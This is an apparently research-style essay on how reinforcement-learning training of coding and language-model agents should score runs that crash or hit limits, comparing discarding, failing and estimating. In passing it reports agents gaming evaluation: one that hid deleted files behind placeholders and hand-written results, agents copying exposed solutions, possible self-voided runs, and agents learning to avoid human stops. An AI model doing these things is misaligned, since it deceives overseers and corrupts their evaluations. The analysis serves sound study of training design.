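Language-model agents do many things that could break a run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software inside a sealed container, and warns that an agent free to run any command will explore dangerous ones. It recommends filtering commands, partly to stop the agent from sabotaging the tests. Training can reinforce behavior that the agent finds through this kind of exploration, but an increase in errors or cut-off runs doesn't show that the agent gained by breaking runs.

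*EmbodyAgent* (2026) has the best-documented increase in errors. Its agent controls a simulated robot by writing and running code. For ten rounds of training, fewer than 5% of test episodes ended in a runtime error. From round 21, such errors were the main cause of failure for more than ten rounds. The transcripts showed that after an error, the error message stayed in the agent's history and influenced what it wrote next. Some attempts still succeeded after several rounds of errors and retries, and training then reinforced everything in those attempts, including the code that had caused the errors. The errors became more common because they occurred in successful attempts, like the traits in Soubki and colleagues' simulation, and not because they let the agent escape failure.

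The reward already deducted 0.05 for each piece of code that produced an error. This penalty, together with measures that cut off repeated error loops and replaced extremely long attempts, eventually reduced runtime errors from 69 to 14 per 100 episodes. Over the same period, the success rate rose from the mid-30s to 84 percent.

A closer parallel to Composer's case is in *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks. A language-model grader penalized invalid tool use too lightly, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward on one group of tasks. The developers changed training so that a malformed tool call immediately ended the episode with zero reward. Training was then stable for the 100 further steps they report. They had also tightened the execution checks and shortened the attempts, so the zero reward may not fully explain the improvement.

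In *EasyPPO* (2026), nearly all runs were eventually cut off when the developers excluded cut-off runs from every part of the update, but nothing suggests that the agent intended this.

*Tmax* describes an agent that accidentally deleted the financial documents it was supposed to extract figures from. In its reasoning, the agent noted that the files were gone and that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. It then tried to hide the damage by creating placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the results by hand. The attempt scored 0. The agent could have tried to void the run by reporting the task as broken, but it tried to pass instead, which made sense if only a pass would earn anything.

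By contrast, in the training environment that *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) built to induce cheating, a program that exits before its tests run counts as a pass.

### Why a deliberate case would be hard to find

Developers usually discover cheating by looking at successes that seem too good. During one early training run for *Maco-RL*, agents copied exposed reference solutions in 12.33% of all attempts on a set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. Anyone who read a handful of the successes would probably have noticed the copying. Voided runs, by contrast, never appear among the successes, and under a discard rule they don't appear among the failures either, so the training reward looks normal without them.

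Reruns can hide cases where an agent voids its own episode, even in research on cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* ran each agent three times on each of 20 hard tasks and retried after any unexpected stop, including when a container ran out of memory or the agent program crashed. Retrying is a sensible way to deal with unreliable machines, but it would also have given another attempt to an agent that crashed its container on a hopeless task.

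Ordinary faults also make it harder to notice when an agent voids its own episodes. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* says that timeouts alone invalidated about 6–7% of all training attempts before KAT-Coder's developers repaired their sandboxes. An agent that voided 1% of attempts would have changed the total by no more than one percentage point, the width of that range.

To detect a learned exploit, developers would have to keep the discarded runs and check whether the agent breaks more runs on tasks it usually fails than on tasks it usually passes. A difference alone would prove little, since hard tasks also put more strain on the machines. Developers could test this better by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, discarding broken runs for one and counting them as failures for the other, then comparing how often each copy's runs break. A difference between the copies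 would show only that the rule had shaped the behaviour. Evidence of intent would have to come from the agent's reasoning just before the break, which is lost if developers delete the transcript along with the run.

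## The case for discarding broken runs

Cursor stopped discarding broken runs after its Composer model learned to produce them. Many other developers still discard them, because a failing score makes the agent less likely to repeat anything it did in the run. Scoring broken runs as failures therefore discourages sound work that a length limit cut off, or whatever the agent was doing when a server crashed.

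### Long answers in DAPO

The best-known version of this argument comes from training on mathematics. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the Chinese company ByteDance and two universities trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to solve competition problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer scored 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The system cut off any answer that reached the limit of 20,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) and by default gave it a punitive score.

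Yu and colleagues object that failing an answer for reaching the length limit can penalize sound reasoning just for being long. Group-relative training gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct solution needed 21,000 tokens but was cut off at 20,480, the update would make every token the model had written less likely. Another answer might open with the same steps, finish in 20,000 tokens and score 1, so training would make those steps less likely because of one answer and more likely because of the other.

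Their remedy, Overlong Filtering, masks the loss of every cut-off answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, averaged 30% over 32 attempts without the filter and 36% with it. They also report that training became much more stable.

Like SynPlanResearch-R1's mask, the filter leaves a cut-off answer's score in the group average, as kalomaze (2026) points out in the blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while 8 wrong answers and 4 cut-off answers each score −1. The group average is −0.5, but the 12 finished answers average −0.33, so training mildly pushes the model towards finishing. kalomaze counts this as a second bias, in addition to the one from dropping the answers.

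Yu and colleagues also introduced a graded penalty, which they call Soft Overlong Punishment. For an answer of L tokens, it is

- 0 if L is at most 16,384,
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480,
- −1 if L is greater than 20,480.

This penalty is added to the score for correctness, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty band, earns 0.5 instead of 1. It still lowers the score for sound reasoning that runs long, but gradually, so the model can learn to shorten its answers before they reach the cut-off. In the paper's list of successive improvements, accuracy rises from 38% to 41% with this penalty and reaches 50% after two further changes to the algorithm.

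The final system did not use Overlong Filtering, although that list includes it. The team built its code on verl, an open-source training library. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because it overlapped with the length penalty. The library's version of the algorithm omits the filter, and its reproduction runs still reached 44% to 52%.

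Without the mask, a cut-off answer that never reaches a conclusion scores −2, with −1 for being wrong and −1 for its length. The most successful version of DAPO therefore counted such answers as failures and penalized them severely. The six-point gain is good evidence that masking works better than an abrupt penalty in this setting, but not that it works better than a graded one.

Masking has a clearer purpose when a model will be used with a longer token limit than it was trained with. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* describes a coding model trained with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, whose developers masked cut-off answers to preserve long reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model scored 57.9% at that limit and 60.6% when the limit was doubled. The model it started from scored 53.0% at both. If training had taught the model to keep its reasoning under 32,000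 tokens, the longer limit might not have helped much.

Agentica credits the filter for this but reports no run without it. With a 16,000-token limit, the same model scored 45.6%, below its starting point of 50.2%, because the limit often cut off its longer answers. Masking suits a limit that exists only to save computing time in training, but is a poor choice if users will impose the same limit.

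Later developers have masked more selectively. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) mask an answer only if it reached the length limit, had not given a wrong result and was not repeating itself. They check for repetition by comparing the answer's last 128 tokens with the 128 before. They mask only a random share of the answers that qualify. When they masked every cut-off answer, accuracy rose quickly and then fell. Training was more stable with the selective mask than with masking all cut-off answers or none.

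### Compact filtering in DeepSWE

A coding agent can run out of steps or time as well as tokens. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent that the company trained with the Agentica team on 4,500 software repair tasks. The agent searches and edits files, runs commands, and calls a "finish" tool to signal that it has solved the problem. Its patch scores 1 if it passes a selection of the project's tests and 0 if it fails any.

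The developers extended DAPO's filter into what they call compact filtering, which masks a run if it reaches the maximum context length (the amount of text the model can take in), uses up its allowance of steps, or times out, for example after 20 minutes of generating text. But if a patch's tests take more than five minutes, they give it a score of 0 instead of masking the run, according to Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, the model's documentation page.

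Together AI's main reason for compact filtering differs from DAPO's. An agent may write a correct patch without knowing it. In Together AI's example, the agent has the right answer within its first ten steps, then patches random files. If it runs out of steps while the tests still pass, a reward would reinforce the random patching along with the fix. Together AI argues that such behaviour accumulates until the training reward collapses. With compact filtering, the agent earns a reward only if it deliberately submits its work, so it has a reason to test the patch thoroughly first. In a comparison on a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, the filter prevented or delayed the collapse.

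The DAPO filter protects sound work from undeserved penalties, whereas this argument is about undeserved rewards. Failing the runs would also remove those rewards, since an unsubmitted patch would score 0 even if it passed the tests. The comparison therefore supports withholding the reward from unsubmitted patches, but not masking those runs rather than failing them. The case for masking still depends on DAPO's argument that a long run may have been going well.

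Together AI also reports that the agent began to write less at each step and take more steps, which it regards as a benefit of the filter. It shows this only for a run with the filter, so something else in the training may have caused the change.

### Dead servers and reruns

Discarding a run is easier to justify when the infrastructure caused the failure. Each round of DeepSWE's training started 512 containers at once, and parallel experiments brought the total into the thousands, which overloaded and eventually crashed the software that managed them. *ClawGym II* discards runs broken by sandbox failures, which it describes as unavoidable and unrelated to the model.

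Suppose a server kills a fraction q of runs at random and the developers score them 0. This multiplies the expected score of every behaviour by 1 − q. The behaviours keep their ranking, so the penalty teaches the agent nothing, but it does add noise. To tell apart two habits with nearly the same success rate p, developers need

(1 − p(1 − q)) / (1 − p)

times as many runs under the failure rule as under the discard rule. Take q = 0.16, the share of early attempts in which KAT-Coder's developers found a sandbox fault. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the failure rule needs 2.4 times as many runs. At 50% it needs 16% more, and at 5% less than 1% more. False failures do the most harm on tasks that the agent usually passes, because real failures are rare there.

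Random faults can also skew what the agent learns if longer runs are more exposed to them. Suppose each command carries a 0.2% risk that the server dies. A careful method takes 200 commands and succeeds in 80% of the runs that survive, while a quick one takes 20 commands and succeeds in 60%. About 67% of the careful runs survive and 96% of the quick ones. If broken runs count as failures, the careful method averages a score of 0.54 and the quick one 0.58, so training favours the worse method. If broken runs are discarded, the averages are 0.80 and 0.60, and training favours the better one. This helps as long as the agent will later work on more reliable machines than those it trained on.

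Reliable machines seem to matter a great deal. Pu and colleagues' agents levelled off at about 47% of tasks before the team stabilised its servers and began to drop runs that the servers had broken. Comparable training later reached 73–74%. The team can't say how much of the gain came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer runs. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* similarly cites sandbox faults as the reason adjusting the training settings alone had not been enough to improve the reward.

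Dropping a run leaves developers with less data, so some training software runs the task again. RLlib is a reinforcement learning library in Ray, a system for spreading computation over many machines. Ray's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* describes an RLlib option that restarts a failed environment without rebuilding the whole worker process that runs it. If an error occurs during a step, the Ray source code adds 1 to a failure count, creates a new environment and reports the failure to the program that requested the step. That program can then discard the data collected so far and try again. If an error occurs during a reset, the code keeps creating new environments until one resets successfully.

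Developers can also trigger a restart themselves by raising a special error meant for unstable environments, such as an outside simulator they have little control over. According to the Ray documentation, raising this error "may lead to infinite loops of resetting the environment". The worker does nothing else during a restart, so an environment that keeps failing can block it indefinitely.

A cap on reruns prevents this. *EmbodyAgent* replaces failed attempts that exceed a million tokens, up to three per group, and then recomputes the advantages from the final set of attempts. It reruns attempts only in training, not in testing.

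### Pruning interrupted experience

Discarding also has a theoretical defence, developed for deliberate human interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies several agents that learn side by side while humans sometimes override them. The aim is for the agents to learn as if nobody had ever interrupted them.

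In one example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, the passenger in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He is afraid to brake when the car behind is very close. The car behind loses a little reward for tailgating but gains more by keeping Adam from braking, so it learns to tailgate. If snow later makes Adam need to brake, he can't brake safely.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose deleting every step at which someone interrupted any of the agents. They prove that an agent then learns the same thing from an action as it would have learned without interruptions, provided that several conditions hold:

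- After every step, each agent receives a signal that tells it whether an interruption took place.
- The learning rule doesn't itself depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the reward and the best action available next, meets this condition. A related method called SARSA uses the action that the agent's current policy picks next, which may be the interrupter's choice, so it fails in its usual form.
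- The agents keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can't be so frequent that they prevent exploration.
- Given the current state and action, the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on what happens next.

The last condition is the important one for broken runs. If x is the state, a the action, r the reward, y the next state and Θ the interruption signal, it is

P(Θ | x, a, r, y) = P(Θ | x, a).

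It holds in their model because an interruption changes which action an agent takes but not the effect of that action. In their counterexample, interruptions happen only when an agent arrives in one particular state, so pruning deletes every arrival and the agent learns that it can never reach that state.

A container that runs out of memory is more like this counterexample than like Adam's braking, because the agent's command leads to the crash and the discard rule deletes the evidence that it does. The theorem therefore gives little support for discarding runs that crash because of the agent's commands.

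It also concerns single steps rather than whole runs. An overseer could interrupt most visits to a hopeless state without misleading these agents, because they would still learn from the remaining visits how bad the state was. Group-relative training uses only the scores of whole runs and keeps no separate value for each state, so dropping the hopeless runs makes everything that led to them look better.

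### When discarding is unbiased

Two lines of algebra give the condition for whole runs. Let R be the score a run would have received if it had finished. Let B be 1 if the run breaks and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the share of runs that break. The average score of the runs that remain is

E[R | B = 0] = E[R(1 − B)] / (1 − q)

= E[R] − Cov(R, B) / (1 − q).

If breaking is independent of how the run was going, the covariance is zero and the average is correct, even if many runs break. If failing runs break more often than successful ones, the covariance is negative and the average is too high. With scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is zero only when breaking and score are independent. For the enormous test suite, which broke only failing runs, the covariance is −0.125, and discarding the broken runs raises the average from the true 0.5 to 0.67.

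The main objection to discarding runs is selection bias, and it applies especially to length limits. kalomaze argues that masking trains the model on a biased subset of its outputs, while users will see all of them. Harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, so a length filter removes a larger share of the runs on hard tasks and gives those tasks less influence on the update. This doesn't bias the comparison between attempts at the same task, because group-relative training calculates a separate baseline for each task. That comparison does become biased if, on a given task, the attempts that wander are both longer and more often wrong.

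*EmbodyAgent*'s replacement rule breaks the independence condition by design, since it replaces very long attempts only if they failed. The rule exists because these attempts take up most of the memory and contain little useful information. The cap of three replacements limits the bias.

Defenders can reply that broken runs are too few to matter. Discarding them causes an error in the average score equal to the fraction of runs that broke, multiplied by the gap between the average of the remaining runs and the average the broken runs would have had. If scores range from 0 to 1, the error can't exceed that fraction. In Pu and colleagues' main experiment, the token limit cut off 0.18% of attempts on average and never more than 2.5% in a single training step. Masking those attempts would have changed the average score over the whole of training by at most 0.18 percentage points. If 16% of runs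 broke, the error could be as large as 16 points.

Pu and colleagues' figure covers only the token limit, but the agent also had a limit of 50 turns and used 42.5 on average. They gave a 0 to attempts that reached the turn limit through the agent's own behaviour, so the agent had a reason to finish. Their result shows that cut-off runs can be rare when they count as failures, but they may not stay rare when they are masked. kalomaze grants that a strong enough length penalty could shorten answers until the mask hardly ever applied, but says many developers who copy DAPO's filter leave the penalty out.

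The other reply is that the cause of the break had nothing to do with the task. If that is true, discarding is unbiased no matter how many runs break. This reply is most convincing when a sandbox never starts, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. It is less convincing when a run crashes halfway through, and least convincing when a run hits a limit on steps or tokens, because the agent's own choices largely determine whether it reaches one.

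Pu and colleagues propose retraining the agent with every dropped run scored as a failure, which would put an upper bound on the effect of dropping crashed runs. They haven't run this experiment, and they didn't record how many runs they dropped.

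## The case for scoring broken runs as failures

Discarding broken runs is unbiased only if the break has nothing to do with how the run was going, and developers can rarely confirm that when a run crashes halfway through. They don't need to under the failure rule, because the run scores as a failure whatever caused the break. An agent therefore gains nothing from a crash that looks like a machine fault. Strict liability in law is similar. Someone who stores explosives pays for any damage the explosives cause, so a court doesn't have to decide whether that person was careless.

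Scoring broken runs as failures also gives the agent a reason to prevent them. Suppose a coding agent can run a project's tests all at once, which crashes the container in 30% of runs, or in small batches, which crashes it in 2%. Its fix is right 60% of the time either way, and crashes are equally likely whether the fix is right or wrong. If crashed runs score 0, running the tests all at once averages 0.42 and running them in batches averages 0.59, so training favours batches. If crashed runs are discarded, both average 0.60, and training doesn't favour either method.

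Developers who accept this argument often still make exceptions for faults they can identify, as *iCoder-27B* does with its closed list of system faults.

*FC-SWE* (2026) gives some evidence that training can suffer when failed attempts aren't scored as failures. Its coding agent gets a second attempt at a problem if the first fails, and each attempt normally earns its own reward. In one variant, the developers gave both attempts the reward for the final result, so a failed first attempt scored 1 if the second succeeded. The success rate dropped partway through training, then recovered. When the developers removed the penalties for each attempt's runtime behaviour, training with this shared reward became unstable. Discarding a failed attempt may have a smaller effect, because it only removes the failure, while the shared reward can count it as a success.

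### Loops that a filter would hide

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) argue against discarding broken runs, based on their experience training a 72-billion-parameter model to repair software. The team, mostly at Nebius AI, ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and first fine-tuned it on the 6,548 runs that passed the tests. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, from 11.4% to 20.5%. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first allowed 40 turns per run and raised the score to 35.7%. The second allowed 80 turns and twice the context, and raised it to 39.0%.

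Each run scored 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 if it didn't, plus a penalty for length. The team adapted this penalty from DAPO's but counted steps instead of tokens. For a run of n steps with a limit of T steps, it is

- 0 if n is less than 10,
- (10 − n)/(T − 10) if n is 10 or more.

With a limit of 40 steps, a 25-step run loses 0.5 and a 40-step run loses 1. An agent that reaches the limit without a fix scores −1, while one that fails within ten steps scores 0. A correct fix that takes all 40 steps also scores 0. The higher limit in the second stage reduced the penalty for a 40-step run to 0.43.

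Golubev and colleagues advise caution with DeepSWE's filter, which discards overlong runs. In their training, such runs often came from an agent stuck in a repetitive loop. Discarding these runs removes the examples that would have taught the agent to stop looping, and Golubev and colleagues warn that loops can then become more frequent.

They present this as an observation. They report no training run with the filter, and they don't say how many of the overlong runs were loops. Golubev and colleagues report that DeepSWE's 32-billion-parameter model, trained with the filter, improved from 23.0% to 42.2% on the same benchmark. The two projects started from different models, so comparing their final scores is weak evidence about the filter's effect, but DeepSWE's result shows that a developer can mask overlong runs and still train a strong agent.

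Golubev and colleagues raise a broader objection, that the training algorithm relies on samples of what the model actually does and a filter breaks this assumption. An accident during their training, which broke the assumption in another way, gives the objection some measured support. An upgrade to the software that generates the model's text switched on settings that excluded unlikely tokens. Scores improved at first, fell after 5 to 10 iterations, and recovered when the team restored the old sampling. The new settings removed single tokens rather than whole runs, so discarding runs may not do the same amount of damage.

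### Scoring malformed output below failure

A length penalty, like any per-step penalty, gives a failing agent a reason to stop early. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counters this by scoring some endings below an ordinary failure. The project, led by the data company Snowflake, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair software and raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 47.4% to 65.0%.

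In the main training runs, a genuine attempt that fails scores 0, and a run that was never a valid attempt scores −1. The scores for each ending are:

- **−1** if the agent writes a malformed tool call or leaves its reasoning block empty, submits without the exact command required, has a single response cut off mid-generation, or falls into degenerate repetition.
- **The test result, which is 0 for an unfinished run,** if the agent reaches the limit of 100 turns or 131,072 tokens, exceeds the limit on its prompt or its completion, outgrows the model's context window, or runs out of clock time.
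- **0 or 1, according to the tests,** if the agent submits normally.

The team switched off its repetition detectors in the main run, so a looping agent would continue until it hit one of the limits and scored 0. The list has no entry for a container that runs out of memory. Any ending outside the first group keeps its test result, so the agent with the wrong fix would apparently score 0 whether it submitted that fix or crashed the container.

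Liu and colleagues argue that scoring malformed output 0, the same as an ordinary failure, would do too little to discourage it. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a task it can't yet solve. Seven are ordinary failures and one ends on turn three with a malformed call. If all eight score 0, every advantage is zero and the training software drops the group, so training does nothing to discourage the malformed call. If the malformed attempt scores −1, the group average is −0.125. The malformed attempt then has an advantage of −0.875 and each ordinary failure has one of +0.125, so training pushes the agent towards real attempts even on a task it never solves.

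The −1 matters more when there is a length penalty. Liu and colleagues' main run has none, and they concede that the override for cut-off responses therefore has almost no effect there. They kept it so that runs with and without a length penalty would differ in only one setting.

They don't compare −1 with 0 directly, and their earlier experiments suggest that 0 can be enough if the developers catch every malformed call. As a stress test, they trained the same model for many passes over 160 tasks that it could sometimes solve. With a public training recipe, the agent received a hint after a malformed call and carried on. If it then succeeded, training reinforced the whole run, including the malformed call. Training with this recipe collapsed by the 11th pass.

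The team then immediately ended any run with malformed output and scored it 0, and did the same to runs that exhausted their budget. Success levelled off at 74.5%, but training began to collapse at the 42nd pass and format problems appeared. The program that read the agent's tool calls was repairing some malformed ones before the check ran, so they could still earn a reward. The check missed six of the 13 kinds of malformed output the team tried. A second check on the raw text caught all 13, and training no longer collapsed. After further fixes to the training system, success reached 95.8%, with malformed output still scored 0.

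Such checks may matter most for smaller models. *SynPlanResearch-R1* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model often collapsed into malformed tool calls after about 40 training steps, which crashed training.

A penalty can also become less effective once a task leaves the training set. In their main training run, Liu and colleagues retired a task as soon as all eight attempts in a group solved it. They later retested 300 retired tasks from one dataset, with four attempts each. Between training steps 350 and 500, the number of attempts that ended in malformed or cut-off output rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, although each would have scored −1 in training. A 9-billion-parameter model they trained the same way showed no such rise.

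### What harsh penalties discourage

Liu and colleagues leave exhausted runs at 0 because a further penalty would discourage exploration. Suppose an agent can fix a bug with a cautious method that succeeds 30% of the time and never breaks the run, or an ambitious one that succeeds 40% of the time but breaks the run 20% of the time. If a success scores 1 and a broken run scores 0, the ambitious method is better, averaging 0.40 against 0.30. Scoring broken runs at −1 lowers the ambitious method's average to 0.20, so training favours the cautious one. Any penalty above 0.5 has the same effect.

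The same pressure can lead an agent to avoid hard tasks altogether if it has an acceptable alternative. Composer, for example, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Scoring broken runs more harshly would make such alternatives more attractive, because the agent would risk a lower score by attempting the task.

Penalties on long runs can also cause rushed submissions. In the first stage of Golubev and colleagues' training, each step beyond the tenth reduced the reward by 1/30 of a point. Another step was worth taking only if it raised the chance of success by more than 3.3 percentage points, and many useful steps, such as reading a file, may not raise it that much on their own. The penalty didn't dominate in practice, since runs grew longer in the second stage, when the penalty per step was less than half as large.

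Golubev and colleagues report that their agent learned to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it was unlikely to work. They attribute this to the all-or-nothing reward for success. Scoring unsubmitted runs as failures adds to the pressure to submit, because a bad patch might pass, and an agent that admits it is stuck earns no more than one whose patch fails. For real use, they would prefer an agent that recognizes when to abstain, and suggest training it to state how confident it is.

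One way to soften these effects is to penalize only failed runs. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, does this with its penalties for idling, reaching the cap and looping. An agent that needs its whole allowance to find the right answer is not penalized for using it, whereas Golubev and colleagues' first-stage formula cancelled the entire reward for a 40-step success. *Long-MDR* still penalizes repeated searches in successful runs, and it gives a total reward of zero to any run with more than one tool call in a round.

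The largest measured loss from a harsh failure score is in *PGPO* (2026). Zheng, Sun and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, with a limit of 50 steps each. A success earned 10 points and a failure 0. When they changed the failure score to −10, the success rate fell from 90.16% to 50.52% on familiar kinds of task and from 84.76% to 39.39% on unfamiliar ones. The −10 applied to every failed run, so the experiment did not test scoring broken runs below other failures.

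The harm seems to have come from the way the training method, GiGPO, credits individual steps. GiGPO adds two advantages, one for the whole run and one for each step. The whole-run advantage compares the run with its group and divides by the standard deviation. With only two possible scores, lowering the worse one from 0 to −10 doubles both the gap between them and the standard deviation, so this advantage stays the same apart from the effect of a small penalty for invalid actions.

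The step-level advantage does change. Each action gets the final reward, which shrinks by 5% with each step back from the end. If a failure scores 0, every action in a failed run gets 0. If it scores −10, the last action gets −10 and an action 40 steps earlier gets about −1.3, even if the earlier action was the mistake. Training may therefore have taught the agent to delay failure instead of avoiding it. Zheng and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they conclude that making failures more distinguishable helps only if the credit for each step is well calibrated.

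This limits what the result implies for the failure rule. If developers score each run only as a whole and divide the scores by their standard deviation, giving broken and failed runs the same low score has the same effect whether that score is 0 or −10. A penalty changes the training signal only if it gives broken runs a different score from failed ones, as Liu and colleagues' −1 does.

### Failures the agent did not earn

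The failure rule also penalizes an agent for faults it did not cause. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which such false failures made up a large share of the data. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can build AI systems. In one task, an agent has 12 hours and four GPUs to train a coding model by reinforcement learning, and it is not allowed to count infrastructure failures as unsuccessful episodes.

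One of the agents, which combined the model MiniMax M3 with OpenAI's Codex tool, set up a training system in which some components reported a different identity from the one they had registered. As a result, the system's health checks cancelled 224 of its 455 trials. The agent then trained the coding model on 72 runs, including 26 cancelled trials that it had labelled as zero. The coding model solved 33 of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks before training and 9 afterwards.

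The false failures can't be blamed for all of this. Zhou and colleagues also report that the learning rate was high, that 369 of the 371 runs the agent had collected came from the untrained model rather than updated versions, and that the training text left out the tools' output. After training, the model often failed to stop reasoning. In 74 of the 100 trials, at least one turn reached the output limit without a tool call, compared with 24 before training. The learning rate or the missing tool output could explain this at least as well as the false failures. If the cancellations were unrelated to what the model was doing, the false failures would mainly have added noise, though a lot of it, since they made up 26 of the 72 runs.

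Cut-off runs can also be false failures, because some have already solved the task. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains another software agent, tested the patches left behind by runs that hit a limit before submitting. About 24.3% of these runs had fixed the problem, so the failure rule would score them wrongly. Together AI would also withhold the reward from them, but the failure rule would make the steps that led to a working fix less likely. Submitting the patch automatically at the limit would score each run on the work it had done, but would sometimes reward an agent that hadn't detected that it was done.

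## The case for estimating how the run would have ended

Giving a broken run a failing score or masking it changes what the run is worth to the agent. Developers who use the estimate rule try to keep that worth unchanged by giving the agent the reward it could have expected from the run. If a coding agent's fix has a 30% chance of passing when the server dies, they score the run 0.3, and the agent has no reason to avoid the crash or to cause it. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes the same aim for agents that people interrupt, with training proceeding after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected.

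Developers rarely know that the chance is 30%. They can predict it, test the work the agent has already done, or restore the run and let it finish.

### Predicting the rest of the run

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value v(s), an estimate of the reward from situation s onwards. After a step that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the algorithm moves v(s) towards a target y. Usually y = r + γv(s′), the step's reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. When the task itself ends, there is no later reward to add, so y = r.

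The choice of target matters when a time limit stops the episode. With y = r, the algorithm learns that the last situation had no future, although the task could have continued. Pardo and colleagues keep y = r + γv(s′) at time limits and use y = r only for endings that belong to the task. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping. It follows from splitting the expected return at the time limit T:

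v(s) = E[rewards up to T + γᵀ⁻ᵗ v(s_T)],

where t is the current step and s_T is the situation at the limit. Leaving out the last term amounts to setting the value of s_T to zero.

Their three-step grid, with goals worth 50 and 20 and a cost of 1 per move, shows how much this can matter. This time the agent, which starts in a random cell, can't see how much time remains. Without bootstrapping, the cells beside the goals come to be worth 49 and 19. Further away, the agent finds that one move in three ends the episode, so

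v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γv(s′)) + ⅓(−1),

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell and γ is 0.99. With bootstrapping, the cell beside the larger goal is still worth 49, but further away v(s) = −1 + γv(s′). By our calculation, a cell five moves from the larger goal is worth about 7 under the first formula and 43 under the second. The agent without bootstrapping heads for the nearest goal. The agent with bootstrapping always heads for the larger one, although it never experiences more than three steps in a row.

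Pardo and colleagues then trained simulated robots to move forward in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps. Bootstrapping significantly improved the results for both a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Even with training episodes of 200 steps, the hopper learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another hopper received the remaining time as an input, and its task actually ended after 300 steps. It learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which gained some distance but would have ended in a fall. In another task, a ball pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes were usually just long enough to reach one target, but in longer tests the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than the standard agent.

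Pardo and colleagues write that the method suits any early ending that the task did not cause, which would include a server failure. But they tested it only on time limits, which fell at the same step whatever the agent did. They also warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions. If every short episode starts from the same place, the agent may never explore later situations, so they recommend varying the starting point. A coding agent normally starts from an untouched project, so the value of its situation after 150 turns can be learned only from runs that reached a similar situation in fewer turns.

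Group-relative training has no v(s), so developers would need a separate model to supply the predictions. *SWE-Master* describes a model that was trained to predict the test results of finished patches and used to choose between candidates. Its predictions were right about three times in four. Predicting the result of an unfinished run is probably harder.

### Human stops that count as endings

A time limit ends a run at a fixed step, but a person watching an agent stops it because of something it did. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* studies emergency stops of this second kind. In its main experiments, a well-trained policy stands in for the human supervisor and stops the agent whenever the agent's action is worse than the best available one by more than a set margin. The agent starts from a policy learned by imitation. During training, it receives a penalty of 1 for each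 stop and a reward for staying close to that starting policy.

In one experiment on a simulated lunar lander, the team removed the explicit penalty for stops, so the agent should have kept its starting policy. But the team also recorded each stop as a termination, with no reward possible afterwards. Losing positive future rewards acted as an unintended penalty, so the agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. In another experiment, agents trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground, because the supervisor intervened when they descended too fast near it.

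The remedy was to treat the stop as a truncation. If e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the target changes from −e to −e + γV(s′). The target then still includes the value of the state after the stop, and the only penalty is the one the developers set.

With this target, the method tolerated many false stops. It succeeded in 99% of tests when training included no false stops, and in 91% when a run of normal length had a 90% chance of one. When that chance rose to 99%, success fell to 61%. The paper attributes the drop to missing data, because a stopped agent never sees the rest of its episode. An estimate can replace the missing reward, but the agent still doesn't see what would have happened.

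These experiments support the estimate rule when someone other than the agent decides to end the run. They don't test an agent that can end the run itself and receive the estimate.

### Testing the work already done

*SWE-Master* tests whatever the agent has written when it reaches a limit, so there is no need to predict how the run would have ended. Its main agent, a 32-billion-parameter model, was limited to 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes per run. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of runs hit one of these limits. The agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting its fix, which the developers attribute to a lack of confidence and to tests stricter than the task required.

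At first, the cut-off runs scored 0. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. Since 24.3% of the cut-off runs already contained a working fix, the zeros were wrong for about 5% of all runs.

The developers then made the system submit the current state of the project whenever a run reached a limit. The reward depends on how the run stopped:

- **The agent submits:** 1 if the patch passes all the tests, 0 if it doesn't.
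- **The run reaches a limit on time, turns or tokens:** 0.5 if the patch passes, 0 if it doesn't.
- **The container or server fails:** the developers mask the run, so it doesn't affect the update.

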